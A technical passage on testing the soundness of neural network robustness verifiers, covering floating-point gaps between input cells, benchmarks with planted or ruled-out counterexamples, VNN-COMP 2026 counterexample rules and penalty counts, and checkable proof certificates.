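A proof by splitting covers only the inputs inside the cells, and rounding can leave some inputs outside them. If a program keeps three decimal places and cuts the range from 0 to 1 into three parts of width 0.333, the last part ends at 0.999, and the program never checks the inputs above that. With 64-bit numbers the gaps are much smaller, but they can still occur. For example, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1.

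Gaps can also appear between neighbouring cells. If cell j starts at j × 0.1 and ends at its start plus 0.1, then in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cell 5 ends at 0.6, but cell 6 starts at 0.6000000000000001.

A program can prevent this by calculating each boundary once and using the stored number for both neighbouring cells. It should also set the outermost boundaries to the exact ends of the range, or slightly beyond them. The cells then cover the range even if rounding makes their widths slightly unequal.

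In exact arithmetic, a tiny gap rarely contains a counterexample. If the margin is at least b on both sides of a gap of width g and changes by at most K per unit, then the margin inside the gap is at least b − K·g/2. But a verifier has to check this before its result counts as a proof, and the argument fails for a rounded network, whose scores can jump.

Gaps matter more when the cells are tiny. In the finest rotation grid from the earlier experiments, rounding to 32 bits can move a boundary by about a quarter of a cell's width.

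Wrongly treating a whole cell as proved is a more serious error. This could happen, for example, if the program runs out of memory on that cell.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Most benchmarks don't come with correct answers, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Three projects build benchmarks whose answers are known in advance.

**SoundnessBench** hides counterexamples inside L-infinity balls. Many verifiers start with a quick attack, so an obvious counterexample would never test the proof procedure. Zhou and colleagues create the problems as follows:

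1. For half of the images, choose a random point in the ball and a random wrong class.
2. Train a network to give the wrong class a slightly higher score at that point. A large difference would make the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, use adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere. Training reuses perturbations from several recent rounds, because new ones alone tend to undo earlier progress.
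4. Discard problems where the chosen point isn't misclassified or where a stronger attack finds a counterexample.

The other images have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every problem has one. The original collection, with 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contained only problems with counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

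**SAT ReLU** encodes logic puzzles as networks, much as the hardness proof described earlier does, so a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. It has 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without.

The table gives 2026 results for seven tools. Each cell lists problems proved robust, valid counterexamples and penalised answers.

| Tool | SoundnessBench, 60 problems | SAT ReLU, 100 problems |
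|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14, 45, 1 | 50, 50, 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14, 39, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |
| PyRAT | 14, 7, 0 | 39, 50, 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14, 13, 8 | 50, 50, 0 |
| CORA | 14, 0, 0 | 50, 49, 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11, 0, 0 | 31, 34, 14 |
| n2v | 0, 14, 0 | 0, 50, 0 |

SuperSimple, whose only attack is projected gradient descent, found none of the counterexamples hidden in SoundnessBench, so hiding them works against that attack. α,β-CROWN found the most, but its team also proposed the benchmark.

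**VeriStress-GT**, by Troxell and colleagues, takes the opposite approach and builds problems that are robust by design. One type starts with a layer that computes

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input x. This always equals t when x lies between a and b. If that interval contains every permitted value of x, the rest of the network receives the same numbers throughout the ball, so its answer can't change however large it is.

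Another type subtracts ReLU(s) from ReLU(s + 0.1). The difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two neurons separately gets a lower bound of −1 when s ranges from −1 to 1.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such problems, with a limit of ten minutes each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | False counterexample claim | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
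| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false claims to numerical tolerances. Some of the claims appeared when the ball's radius was 0.999 times the largest safe radius, where a tiny error can make a safe point look like a counterexample.

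Test problems that are known to be robust can't reveal false proofs, the more dangerous error, because "robust" is the correct answer to all of them. A separate test, with a radius slightly too large to be safe, exposed the bug with the list of wrong classes. Some of the "known" answers also have not been proved mathematically. For the 22 polynomial networks, they rest on a numerical search from 50 starting points, which found no point where the margin reached zero but could have missed one.

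### A stricter check on counterexamples

When the competition checks a counterexample, it must decide how much rounding error to allow. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted set. Suppose x may be at most 0.5 and the network first fails at 0.50005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove robustness while another submitted a counterexample that the competition accepted.

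In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute another tool's proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still received full points, but the organisers couldn't use the result to penalise other tools.

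Because the reference program also rounds, it would accept x = 0.03 as a counterexample in the one-input network above, so a verifier with a correct proof in exact arithmetic would receive a penalty.

### What the 2026 error counts include

The competition's main track recorded the following numbers of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE means counterexample:

| Tool | Count |
|---|---|
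| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's results are consistent with its developer's report of a bug in the counterexample output. On safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark with 662 non-robust problems, Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for a counterexample.

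On safeNLP, NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties and found 573 valid counterexamples, while nnenum received 54 of its 58 penalties and found 579 valid counterexamples. For each tool, the penalties and valid counterexamples add up to less than 662, so all of these penalties could come from invalid counterexamples, but the totals don't rule out false proofs.

ACT received three penalties on the aircraft networks, and at least two of them can't be for false proofs. A false proof is possible only on a problem that has a counterexample. There were 47 such problems, and ACT correctly found counterexamples for 46 of them, so it could have falsely proved at most one.

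The counts can also miss errors. SobolBox searches for the lowest and highest outputs by sampling and optimisation, then reports "robust" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. On one benchmark of image generators, it received two penalties. It also received credit for nine "proofs", one more than any other tool, because nobody had refuted them.

ACT includes a check that could catch some bugs earlier. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the values lie within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error even if the verifier's final answer is right.

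### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also supply evidence for every "robust" answer, so that users wouldn't have to trust its code. For a branch-and-bound proof, the evidence would be the splits and a short calculation for each final part. For the earlier proof about the two-neuron network, it would be the three final parts, each with the calculation showing that the margin is at least 0.75.

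A checker only has to confirm that the three parts cover every case and that each calculation is correct. It doesn't need the verifier's methods for choosing splits or finding bounds, so it can be much smaller than the verifier.

The evidence can still be very large. A proof with a million final parts, each storing one number for each of 5,000 neurons, would contain five billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Checking them with exact fractions avoids rounding errors but can be slow. Murray found exact fractions too slow even for bounding the norms of large weight matrices, and instead used 64-bit numbers with a proven limit on the rounding error.

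A developer can also prove the verifier correct, as with the exact-fraction certifier that Murray tested. This avoids storing evidence for every image, but the proof has to apply to the program that people run. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory behind the new certifier, but the Python program used in the experiments has no such proof.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers each depend on a particular base verifier, so they can't check answers from most other tools. The competition doesn't yet require proofs for "robust" answers, although Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.
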